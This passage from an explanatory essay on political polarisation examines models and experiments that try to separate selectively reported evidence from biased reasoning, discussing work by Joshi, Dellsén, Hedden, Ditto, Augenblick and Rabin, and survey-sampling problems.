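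If everyone trusts every report, they all soon learn that B is better. About 39% of the reports contain more failures than successes, but these errors average out across the community. Among 200 people, about 100 test B on a given question in the first round, and their combined reports typically multiply a listener's odds that B is better by about 55.

In the model, people also mistrust those who disagree with them. The further apart two people's credences are across all three questions, the more each discounts the other's reports. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on two of the questions, but on the third Ana has a credence of 0.9 that B is better and Ben has a credence of 0.3, so the distance between them is 0.6. Davis multiplies the distance by a mistrust factor of 2, and the listener ignores the report if the result is 1 or more. Ana and Ben therefore learn nothing from each other, even about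 the questions on which they agree. If they had been only 0.2 apart, each would have moved 60% as far as someone who trusted the report fully. Weatherall and O'Connor's own formula also takes into account how probable the listener thought the reported result was.

People who mistrust those they disagree with on one question also ignore their evidence on other questions, so they learn less about those too. If someone trusts only five of the hundred testers, those five reports will typically multiply their odds by 1.2 instead of 55, and will point the wrong way about a third of the time. Anyone who concludes that A is better stops testing B, so a group that doubts B produces no evidence that could correct it and ignores the people who have some. After 20 rounds of Davis's simulation, some of the 200 people had learned the truth about all three questions, while the rest had formed factions that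 were each wrong about at least one.

This is also selected evidence, but the listeners do the selecting, by screening out reports from people they already disagree with.

The model explains factions better than it explains two opposing camps. If equal numbers of people held each of the eight possible combinations of beliefs, there would be factions but no correlation between beliefs in the population as a whole. A related model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which simulated people copy cultural traits from neighbours who are already similar to them, may help explain the two camps. Under some assumptions, communities of 10,000 ended up with only about two groups on average, far fewer than in communities of moderate size.

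Weatherall and O'Connor think there is something reasonable about discounting people whose beliefs seem badly wrong, and conclude that a strategy each person can defend may make the community less accurate. Davis instead thinks the results are bad because people's trust doesn't match how trustworthy others are. People who ignore those who disagree with them assume that those people's reports are misleading, which is false in the model because everyone reports honestly.

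Davis's objection describes the model fairly, but one of his readers pointed out that real people often slant their reports towards what they already believe. If most people start out wrong and everyone believes everyone else, the whole community might settle on the wrong answers, which could be worse than splitting into factions. Another reader noted that if nobody ever ignored a report completely, enough evidence would eventually bring everyone to the truth, and thought the community would learn much faster if people who preferred A occasionally tried B. Both points seem right for the model, though slow convergence may not help much if a decision is urgent.

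### Can one side be wrong about everything?

Joshi uses partisan correlation to challenge people who confidently hold all of one side's opinions. If they are right about all nine of Cullen's issues, their opponents are wrong about all nine. Someone who knew nothing and answered yes or no by tossing a coin would get all nine wrong only once in 512 attempts on average. Joshi calls people who do worse than chance "anti-reliable", and argues that it is hard to see what could make millions of people anti-reliable on unrelated subjects.

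He contrasts this with a difficult physics test. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, and everyone else's would be scattered. Disagreeing with the public gives physicists no reason for doubt, because there is only one cluster, whereas American politics has two.

A single mistake can make someone consistently wrong within one subject, as when an engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets every calculation about a landing wrong. But no such mistake seems to connect people's views on guns, abortion and the minimum wage. Joshi considers several general failings that might make one side consistently wrong across such issues. A lack of intelligence would produce scattered errors, not consistent ones. Distrust of experts isn't confined to one side, since conservatives are often closer to economists on economic policy, and more liberals than conservatives regard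 astrology as scientific. Experiments have found that both sides are about equally prone to misread data that contradict their politics. Conservatives may pay more attention to threats, but whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous the world is. Joshi concludes that people who hold one side's whole set of views should be less confident in them.

Selective reporting explains the two clusters without implying that either side is anti-reliable. Suppose the *Herald* and the *Post* take opposite positions on nine unrelated questions and slant their coverage of each. Their readers will be 94% sure of their own paper's answer every time, whatever the full evidence shows, so they will be wrong whenever that evidence goes against their paper. If the *Herald* is right on five of the questions, its readers will be right on five and the *Post*'s readers on four. Both groups do about as well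 as they would by guessing, despite being 94% sure of each answer.

A *Herald* reader who is 94% sure of each of nine unrelated answers should think there is a 58% chance that all nine are right. If the *Herald* chose its positions for reasons unconnected with the truth, the real chance is 1 in 512. This supports Joshi's conclusion. He suggests the same explanation, noting that liberals and conservatives tend to see different news, and thinks each side may be responding rationally to the evidence it has. His main remedy is to look for the best evidence on the other side, which in the town would mean reading the *Post*.

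### Is one side's evidence worse?

In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén replies that misleading evidence might make one side wrong again and again, without any strange psychology. If one side gets its information from unreliable news sources, it will make mistakes on every subject those sources cover.

This only shifts Joshi's question from the readers to the *Post*. The *Post*'s slant makes its readers wrong on every question only if the *Post* is wrong on every question, so we still need to know why the paper or its party keeps choosing the wrong side. That could happen if one party followed good evidence on every issue and its rival always took the opposite position to stand out, but each party could say this about the other. Joshi makes a similar point about the idea that powerful interests combine unrelated false claims to win votes, since both parties have to build coalitions.

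Dellsén also replies that partisans don't need to think their side is always right. A person can sensibly trust a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time, because nobody can tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong. This is true, but a partisan who takes it seriously will no longer be confident that the whole bundle is right.

Dellsén mainly argues that it is often rational to distrust people on one subject because they are wrong about another. If someone is wrong about climate change, they must have reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. Either makes them somewhat more likely to be wrong about whether a vaccine causes autism too, especially if they use the same sources for both. So it makes sense to give their opinion on vaccines less weight, and when everyone does this, opinions on unrelated subjects become correlated.

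A calculation shows how much distrust this justifies. Suppose half of all people have good sources and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have poor sources and are right 50% of the time. A stranger will be right about vaccines 65% of the time. Someone who is wrong about climate change has a 71% chance of having poor sources, so they will be right about vaccines 59% of the time. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a stranger's, but it should still move a listener slightly towards their view.

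As such a person gets more questions wrong, the figure approaches 50%, where their opinion is worthless, but never falls below it. People would have a reason to believe the opposite of what their opponents say only if their opponents did worse than chance. In a later paper, *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, Joshi notes that the comparison with chance is the one that matters for updating beliefs.

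Dellsén's argument also depends on the listener being right about climate change. A *Herald* reader and a *Post* reader, each 94% sure about the reservoir, could use the same argument to dismiss each other's views on the reading method. Dellsén accepts that reasoning can make sense for each person and still be bad for the community, and recommends changing institutions such as the media instead of blaming individuals.

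### A cluster around the truth

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. He imagines a large population answering unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves and have a 60% chance of being right on each question. Others copy all of an opinion leader's answers.

With ten questions, only about 6 in 1,000 of the independent thinkers will get everything right. Any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer, at about 4 in 1,000, and sets with more mistakes are rarer still. The most common set of answers among independent thinkers is therefore the correct one, and any other cluster must consist of people copying a leader. If there are two clusters, someone in the middle of one who doesn't know which kind it is has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, compared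 with 0.6% for an independent thinker.

Hedden also denies that the people in the other cluster are anti-reliable. Their leader was right 60% of the time, like everyone else, and happened to be wrong on the questions where the clusters differ. Liberals and conservatives agree on a huge number of things that nobody thinks of as political issues any more, such as that slavery should be illegal.

The model supports partisans' confidence in their views less than it might seem to. Hedden accepts that, without other evidence about which cluster is correct, a person's confidence in each disputed answer should fall from 60% to about 50%. So he and Joshi give similar advice about the questions people actually argue about. The correct cluster can also be tiny. Among a million independent thinkers, about 6,000 would get all ten questions right, and Hedden says that neither of the big American clusters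 has to be the correct one.

Selected evidence can also undermine Hedden's assumption that independent thinkers are right more often than not on every question. Suppose the published evidence is misleading on three of the ten questions, so that independent thinkers are right only 30% of the time on those three. They will still cluster, but around a set of seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which will be nearly thirteen times as common as the fully correct set. Hedden's result therefore requires the evidence available to careful people to support the right answer on every question.

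### Are the issues really unrelated?

Joshi's argument is much weaker if the issues share an underlying principle, because one mistake could then make a side wrong about all of them. Hedden points out that issues can be related even when one position doesn't commit a person to another. Someone can support public schools and oppose public health care, but a reason to support one is often a reason to support the other.

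None of the principles that might unite the bundle covers all of it. A preference for small government doesn't explain why conservatives want to ban abortion or spend more on border security. Concern for the worst off might unite liberal views on immigration, affirmative action and the minimum wage, but Joshi replies that someone could share this concern and still take the conservative side on all three. They might think that minimum wages put poor people out of work, that affirmative action harms the students it is meant to help, and that the country should admit people from Ethiopia before people from Mexico, which is richer. Whether they are right depends on separate factual disputes.

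Religion is a better explanation, and Joshi accepts that it may link views on abortion and same-sex marriage. A secular liberal could then attribute their opponents' errors on both questions to a single mistake about religion, and a religious conservative could do the same.

Grouping issues in this way reduces the problem but does not remove it. If nine issues came down to three independent principles, a side that chose its principles without regard to the truth would have a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right, instead of 1 in 512. Partisans would still have to explain why their opponents were wrong about all three. The challenge would disappear only if a single principle settled every issue. This is why Joshi thinks it hardly applies to libertarians or Marxists, who may derive most of their opinions from one theory.

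## Can data on people's beliefs separate selected evidence from biased reasoning?

Partisans who think their opponents are wrong about many things usually blame bias. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 American visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average member of each party. Democrats thought Republicans were much more biased than Democrats, and Republicans thought the opposite. Selected evidence offers a more charitable explanation, in which readers of the *Herald* and the *Post* reason in the same way from different facts.

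An ordinary survey can't distinguish between selected evidence and biased reasoning, because it records opinions without the evidence behind them. Psychologists have therefore given the same evidence to people who disagree. If the two sides then move further apart, neither is necessarily reasoning badly, because they came to the experiment with different earlier evidence, which can change what the new evidence means.

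### Two sides read the same two studies

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that it does, and opponents that it doesn't. Many later experiments, though not all, have found this kind of polarisation.

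*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) explains when it must be a mistake for two people's beliefs to move in opposite directions on the same evidence. If they agree on how probable a result is when a claim is true and when it is false, the result multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so their credences must move in the same direction. Their credences can reasonably move in opposite directions only if the two people disagree about something else that affects what the result means. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so the same board raises Alice's opinion of Smith and lowers Bob's.

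People in the death penalty experiment may have disagreed about how the evidence was selected. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) suppose that murders would normally rise in one place in ten, and that the death penalty, if it works, prevents one rise in ten. In their example, some people think governments adopt the death penalty when murders are already climbing, so that murders would rise in eight in ten of these places without it. Others think governments adopt it for unrelated political reasons, so that murders would rise in only one in ten.

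A study now follows two places that have adopted the death penalty, and finds murders rose in one and fell in the other. For people in the first group, the chance of a rise in each place is 0.72 if the death penalty works and 0.8 if it doesn't. One rise and one fall therefore has a probability of 0.40 if it works (2 × 0.72 × 0.28) and 0.32 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.26 in favour of deterrence. For people in the second group, the chance of a rise is 0.09 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the probabilities are 0.164 and 0.18, and the likelihood ratio is 0.91, slightly against deterrence. The results move the groups in opposite directions because the first expected murders to rise in most places and is more surprised by the fall, while the second expected few rises and is more surprised by the rise.

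Suppose one person is sure of the first view, another is sure of the second, and both start with a credence of 0.5 in deterrence. This study will move them to 0.56 and 0.48, and another with the same result will move them to 0.61 and 0.45. An experimenter who recruited them between the two studies would see a supporter and an opponent read the same mixed evidence and both become more confident in their views.

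This also explains why whole groups polarise, not just occasional pairs. The first study had already sorted people, so most of those who believed in deterrence would read the second study as support for it. If belief in deterrence were unrelated to how people would read the second study, as many pairs would move together as apart. The people in Benoît and Dubra's own example are less certain about why places adopt the death penalty, and they also learn about this from the studies. Their beliefs will eventually converge, but the population may polarise along the way.

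Jern and colleagues offer another explanation, in which people distrust researchers. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. She expects a study to find the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right. If they are wrong, she thinks their bias makes either result equally likely. The chance of getting one study on each side is then 50% if the experts are wrong and 18% if they are right. Alice therefore takes the mixed results as a sign that the experts are wrong, and becomes 88% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and thinks the experts believe that it does. The same results lower his confidence that it deters murder from 20% to 12%.

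This requires both sides to think that most experts are against them, which is a convenient assumption. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants in 1979 reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out. Benoît and Dubra's account is easier to test, because it predicts when polarisation should stop. They use a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that had put American forces on alert for three minutes. Supporters became more favourable and opponents less so. Most participants already knew about the incident, so those who were impressed that the safeguards had worked may have become supporters for that reason. On this account, if the same people read conflicting evidence of an unfamiliar kind, such as experiments on how people weigh risks and brain research on how they react to threats, their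 reactions should depend little on their original side. If they were defending their opinions, they should polarise on any mixed evidence.

### Looking harder for flaws

People might also polarise because they read unwelcome studies more carefully. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, contrasts these readers with a dogmatist, who dismisses all contrary evidence on the grounds that it must be misleading. Participants in these experiments usually spend more time on the studies they dislike instead of dismissing them outright, and the faults they find are largely genuine.

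Suppose that each of the two studies would triple the odds in favour of its conclusion if sound, but that both contain a serious flaw that only a careful reader will spot. A supporter with a credence of 0.8 finds the flaw in the unwelcome study and gives that study no weight, but accepts the welcome one as sound and moves to 0.92. An opponent who starts at 0.2 does the reverse and moves to 0.08, although the flaw each of them found is real.

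Kelly describes a similar process in how people explain facts. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter will probably credit the death penalty and look no further, while an opponent will look for another cause. An opponent who finds a plausible one is right to give the comparison less weight, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on what else could explain it. Kelly separates how long to spend examining a study, which depends on practical matters such as having a plane to catch, from how confident to be given what one has found.

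Both readers have reasonable grounds for each criticism they make, but they know, or could know, that they searched only the unwelcome study for flaws. Their list of flaws is evidence they selected themselves, like the list a critic would make by noticing every aggressive comment Professor Polder made. A reader who remembered this would suspect that the welcome study had flaws too. So biased reasoning and selected evidence aren't always rival explanations, since one way of being biased is to select evidence for oneself and then forget having done so.

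### What 51 experiments measured

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment gave people information that was as similar as possible except for which side it favoured. In the 1979 experiment, for example, some participants saw a method produce evidence of deterrence, while others saw the same method produce the opposite result. People rated the information more highly when it suited their politics. The average correlation between political fit and rating was 0.245, and it was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

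Rating identical methods differently depending on the result is not clear evidence of bias, because someone who reasons correctly will also do it to some extent. Suppose that half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others are no better than a coin toss, and people can't see which are which. Someone who is 80% confident in deterrence should think a study that finds deterrence has a 60% chance of being sound, and one that finds none has a 34% chance, because the second result is more likely to be a mistake if their opinion is right. Teachers do the same when they check a surprising exam result more carefully than an expected one.

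In this example, the two results cancel out, and the person's credence in deterrence stays at 0.8. So someone with a strong prior opinion can reasonably rate the two studies differently, but needs a further reason, like those above, to become more extreme. The ratings Ditto and colleagues collected are therefore in one way weaker evidence of bias than the polarisation in the original experiment.

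Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on prior beliefs are very hard to rule out. They tried to limit the problem by accepting only experiments with closely matched information and excluding those that measured only a general attitude, such as support for the death penalty after reading a study. Their comparison of liberals and conservatives is more secure than their estimate of the amount of bias. Whichever explanation is right, the comparison gives neither party much reason to think the other is uniquely unreasonable.

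### Does the order matter?

One way round the problem is to look for something a correct reasoner would never do, whatever they believed beforehand. Multiplying the odds by likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, since doubling and then tripling the odds is the same as tripling and then doubling them. If people reach different conclusions when the same facts arrive in a different order, something other than the likelihood ratios must be affecting how they treat those facts.

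Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order of information to test for motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that favours the conclusion they want. They chose real American ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants read reasons for or against a proposal and learned which politicians had endorsed it, either before or after reading the reasons. If people want their party to be right, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first, because it should make them resist reasons that go against it.

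An endorsement from their own party influenced people's voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason, but it mattered no more when it came first. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. People also rated reasons that matched their party's position as more persuasive, as they had in earlier experiments. Little and Nunnari point out that sincere people who think their party usually supports good policies would do the same.

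In a second experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Everyone had the same information by the end, so knowing their side early seems to have changed how people read it. Those who knew early were also more likely to use the facts that suited their side in their arguments, but they weren't significantly better at remembering them.

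Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may encourage motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. If so, politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. But ordinary voters may still form their opinions unfairly. Every participant read what the researchers gave them, so the experiments couldn't detect people who avoid unwelcome news. They also couldn't detect a motive that was equally strong in both orders, such as a dislike of the proposal itself.

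Other experiments use evidence with a known correct interpretation. Little and Nunnari describe one by Michael Thaler, in which people give an estimate that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message saying that the answer is higher or lower than their estimate, from a source that may or may not be truthful. Because both messages seem equally likely, neither should affect how much they trust the source. But people trusted the source more when they liked the message. Prior beliefs can't explain this, so motivated reasoning exists. However, messages this artificial are rare outside the laboratory, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much motivated reasoning contributes to political disagreement.

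### How far should a belief move?

All these experiments require researchers to control the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of someone's credences over time. It compares how much the credences moved with how much more certain the person became.

Suppose that someone has a credence of p and, after new evidence, a credence of q. The belief movement in that step is the squared change, (q − p)². Their uncertainty before the evidence is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0 when they are certain either way. Afterwards it is q(1 − q). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

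(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)].

When this is multiplied out, the q² terms cancel, and the rest simplifies to

(2p − 1)(p − q).

Before the evidence arrives, p is known and only q is uncertain. Someone who updates correctly can't expect their belief to move in a particular direction, for the same reason that a speaker can't expect to push an informed listener one way on average. The average value of q is therefore p, so the average of (p − q) is 0, and so is the average of the whole expression. This is true at every step, so over any period a correct updater's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

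Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in an earlier draft, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and someone who wants to know whether both will be heads. Their credence starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. Each case is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is also 3/16 (0.25 × 0.75), and the tosses remove all of it.

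The resident who read four one-sided accounts of the tram had credences of 50%, 97%, 11%, 80% and 50%. The squared changes are about 0.22, 0.74, 0.47 and 0.09, so the total movement is 1.52. The resident's uncertainty was 0.25 at both the beginning and the end. A correct updater who starts at 50% has only 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, so their expected movement is at most 0.25, about a sixth of the resident's.

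One sequence of beliefs still proves little, because the rule holds only on average. The neighbour who knew there were exactly twenty facts reasoned correctly about them, yet went from 50% to 54%, 29%, 77% and back to 50%, a movement of 0.37 with no fall in uncertainty.

The resident's 1.52 is more extreme, but it is hard to say how much more. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.25 or less, it can reach 1.52 at most about one time in six. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement can exceed about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Their calculations suggest that the real limit is nearer 1.31, which would put the resident's movement above it. Even a one-in-twenty event will happen to many people in a large population, and they are the most likely to tell the story. Scott Alexander probably wouldn't have written about his reading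 of ancient history if his opinion had barely moved.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Many sequences together are much more informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts at any time. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Careless reporting could cause some excess movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this much. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, especially if they made many forecasts, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait.

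Augenblick and Rabin also examined a baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning, updated play by play in 11,753 games. The estimates moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, which can be read as probabilities, moved about 5% too much across more than 286,000 sporting events, and only 1% too much after the researchers removed tiny trades. So the market came much closer to the rule than the individual forecasters did, although the questions were very different.

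Excess movement in beliefs indicates an error but doesn't identify which one. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people's beliefs move too much if they overreact to new evidence or partly forget what they knew before. In one simulation, even slightly underweighting their existing odds (by raising them to the power 0.95) made people's beliefs move 14% too much.

Selection neglect and biased reasoning can produce the same credence. Suppose one reader of the pamphlet takes its five facts at face value and reports a credence of 97%. Another realises that the author chose the facts and that a credence of 54% would be about right, but still reports 97% because the facts are so vivid. The first reader misjudged how the evidence was selected and the second misweighed it, but their reported credences alone can't show which error each made.

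Selection neglect can also produce too little movement. Suppose a friend sends someone seven facts in favour of the tram, one at a time, and each doubles their odds, so their credence rises smoothly from 50% to 99%. The movement is only 0.06, but their uncertainty falls by 0.24. This person is making the same mistake as the resident, but the test gives the opposite result because the friend's selection rule never changed. One smooth climb isn't evidence of a mistake, though, because a correct updater who receives a long series of weak clues may climb in the same way.

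The result can change again once people learn the truth. If the friend only sends facts that fit the reader's first guess, about half of readers will be 99% sure of something false, and their credence will drop by almost 1 when they find out. Averaged over all readers, total movement will then be about 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 it should be. Augenblick and Rabin found the same reversal in their model of confirmation bias. Geopolitical forecasts and baseball games are eventually settled, but many political disputes aren't, so the test may miss entrenched beliefs in the cases where people most want to detect them. People must also report their credences repeatedly for the test to work, while most political surveys ask only which side someone is on.

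### Which questions do pollsters ask?

Survey questions are not a random sample of the issues people have opinions about. Pollsters mostly ask about issues in the news, which are often there because the parties disagree about them. Surveys can therefore make it look as if people's opinions in general follow party lines, when they do so most on the issues pollsters tend to ask about.

Suppose people have opinions on 100 issues. On 20 of them, opinion has a correlation of 0.5 with party, and on the other 80 it has none. A pollster who asks only about the 20 will report an average correlation with party of 0.5, but the average across all 100 issues is 0.1. The distortion is even larger for pairs of issues. If party is the only thing connecting people's opinions, the correlation between any two of the 20 issues is 0.25, but the average across all pairs of the 100 issues is about 0.01.

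Choosing issues this way doesn't create the correlations among them. If opinions about abortion and gun control are correlated, that needs an explanation however the pollster chose the issues. But correlations among issues chosen this way, such as Cullen's nine contested issues, can't show how closely people's other opinions are linked, so they can't establish that people's opinions on everything go together.

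Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. According to an article in The Fulcrum, pollsters sometimes make people choose between election security and access to voting, which suggests that the parties are far apart. When pollsters ask about each separately, they find that large majorities in both parties want the federal government to ensure access for everyone, and that there is common ground on requiring paper backups for voting machines. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* used daily Gallup polls and found that small differences in wording, and in the survey's other questions, could inflate the link between people's view of the economy and their approval of politicians.

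A pollster could also choose questions to show agreement. In a 2026 newspaper column, the opinion researcher Steven Kull lists policies with majority support in both parties. For example, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported requiring AI systems to pass government-designed safety tests before they make important decisions about hiring, loans or health coverage. He argues that the public isn't driving polarisation. A nearly identical column in the Miami Herald adds that people hear mostly about disagreement because conflict is newsworthy. The polls do show plenty of agreement, but Kull's list, like a list of the most divisive issues, isn't a random sample, so it can't show how common agreement is.

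Topic sampling addresses this directly. Researchers list all the issues of a certain kind, draw perhaps 25 to 50 at random, and run the same study on each, so they can estimate both the average result and how much it varies. Political scientists have used this method to test how far people adopt a position after learning that their party holds it, and found that the effect varies considerably from one policy to another. A study of a single policy could therefore have reported a large effect or a small one. Topic sampling would also give a fairer estimate of partisan correlation, although researchers would still have to decide which issues belong on the list. A list taken from bills before Congress would probably differ from one taken from voters' own concerns.

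The people who answer surveys are also a selected group. Fewer than one in ten people now respond to most American polling organisations. This can distort results if those who respond have different opinions from those who don't, and people who enjoy politics may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization* gives reasons to doubt that the public is as polarised as polls suggest, and finds that the effect of falling response rates differs between policy areas. Some respondents may also give answers that favour their party rather than answers they believe. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, cite a 2010 poll in which 57% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Researchers have usually treated gaps like this as real differences in belief, but people can also give such answers to express dislike.

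### Designs that could separate the causes

Assigning evidence at random separates its effect on beliefs from differences between the people who choose to see it. When Broockman and Kalla paid randomly chosen Fox viewers to watch CNN, any later difference between them and the other viewers had to come from the offer, not from the kind of person who prefers CNN. But the experiment couldn't show whether viewers took CNN's selection of what to report at face value, or made some allowance for it and still learned something.

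Showing people the missing items would help to separate selected evidence from biased reasoning. In Enke's number experiment, a control group saw the same information as everyone else but had nothing left to infer. A political version could use the town with two newspapers. One random group would read the *Herald*'s six facts about the reservoir, knowing that there are five on each side and that the paper left out four unfavourable ones. Another group would read all ten. People who allow for selection should answer about 50% in both groups, while people who neglect it should answer near 94% after reading the *Herald*.

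The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a subject on which the parties disagree. If Democrats and Republicans with the same starting credence react differently to the full set of ten facts, the selection of those facts can't be the reason. If they react alike to the full set but differ from people who read only six, selection neglect is the better explanation. Matching people on starting credence isn't quite enough, because in Benoît and Dubra's example two people have the same credence and still interpret a study differently. Researchers would also need to ask what participants believe about how places came to adopt a policy, or how the studies came to be published.

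Better still, researchers could create those beliefs themselves. They could tell a random half of the participants that governments adopt a certain policy when a problem is getting worse, and tell the other half that governments adopt it for unrelated reasons. Everyone would then read the same mixed results. The researchers would know how much each half's views should shift, so they could measure any further shift among people with a political reason to want one answer.

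Outside the laboratory, researchers can record what people see, as Wittenberg and colleagues did with web browsing and Broockman and Kalla did with television. From such a record, a researcher could roughly estimate what someone would believe if they took every item at face value, and what they would believe if they allowed for how each outlet selects its stories, then compare both estimates with the person's stated beliefs. Weighing real news stories is much harder than counting coloured balls, so the comparison would be useful only if the two estimates were far apart.

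Even a complete record of the evidence that reached a person can miss selection in what they noticed. A recording of all Professor Polder's comments wouldn't show what his critics and his fans each noticed in them. Little and Nunnari partly addressed this by asking participants what they remembered and checking which facts they used in their arguments.

A record of what people saw also can't show whether the evidence shaped their beliefs or they chose the evidence because of their beliefs. Someone may read the *Post* because they are already sure that the tram was a waste of money. Researchers can separate the two by recording what people see and also changing part of it at random. Batista and Griffiths recorded each participant's whole conversation with a chatbot and assigned the kind of chatbot at random, so participants didn't choose the rule that selected their evidence.
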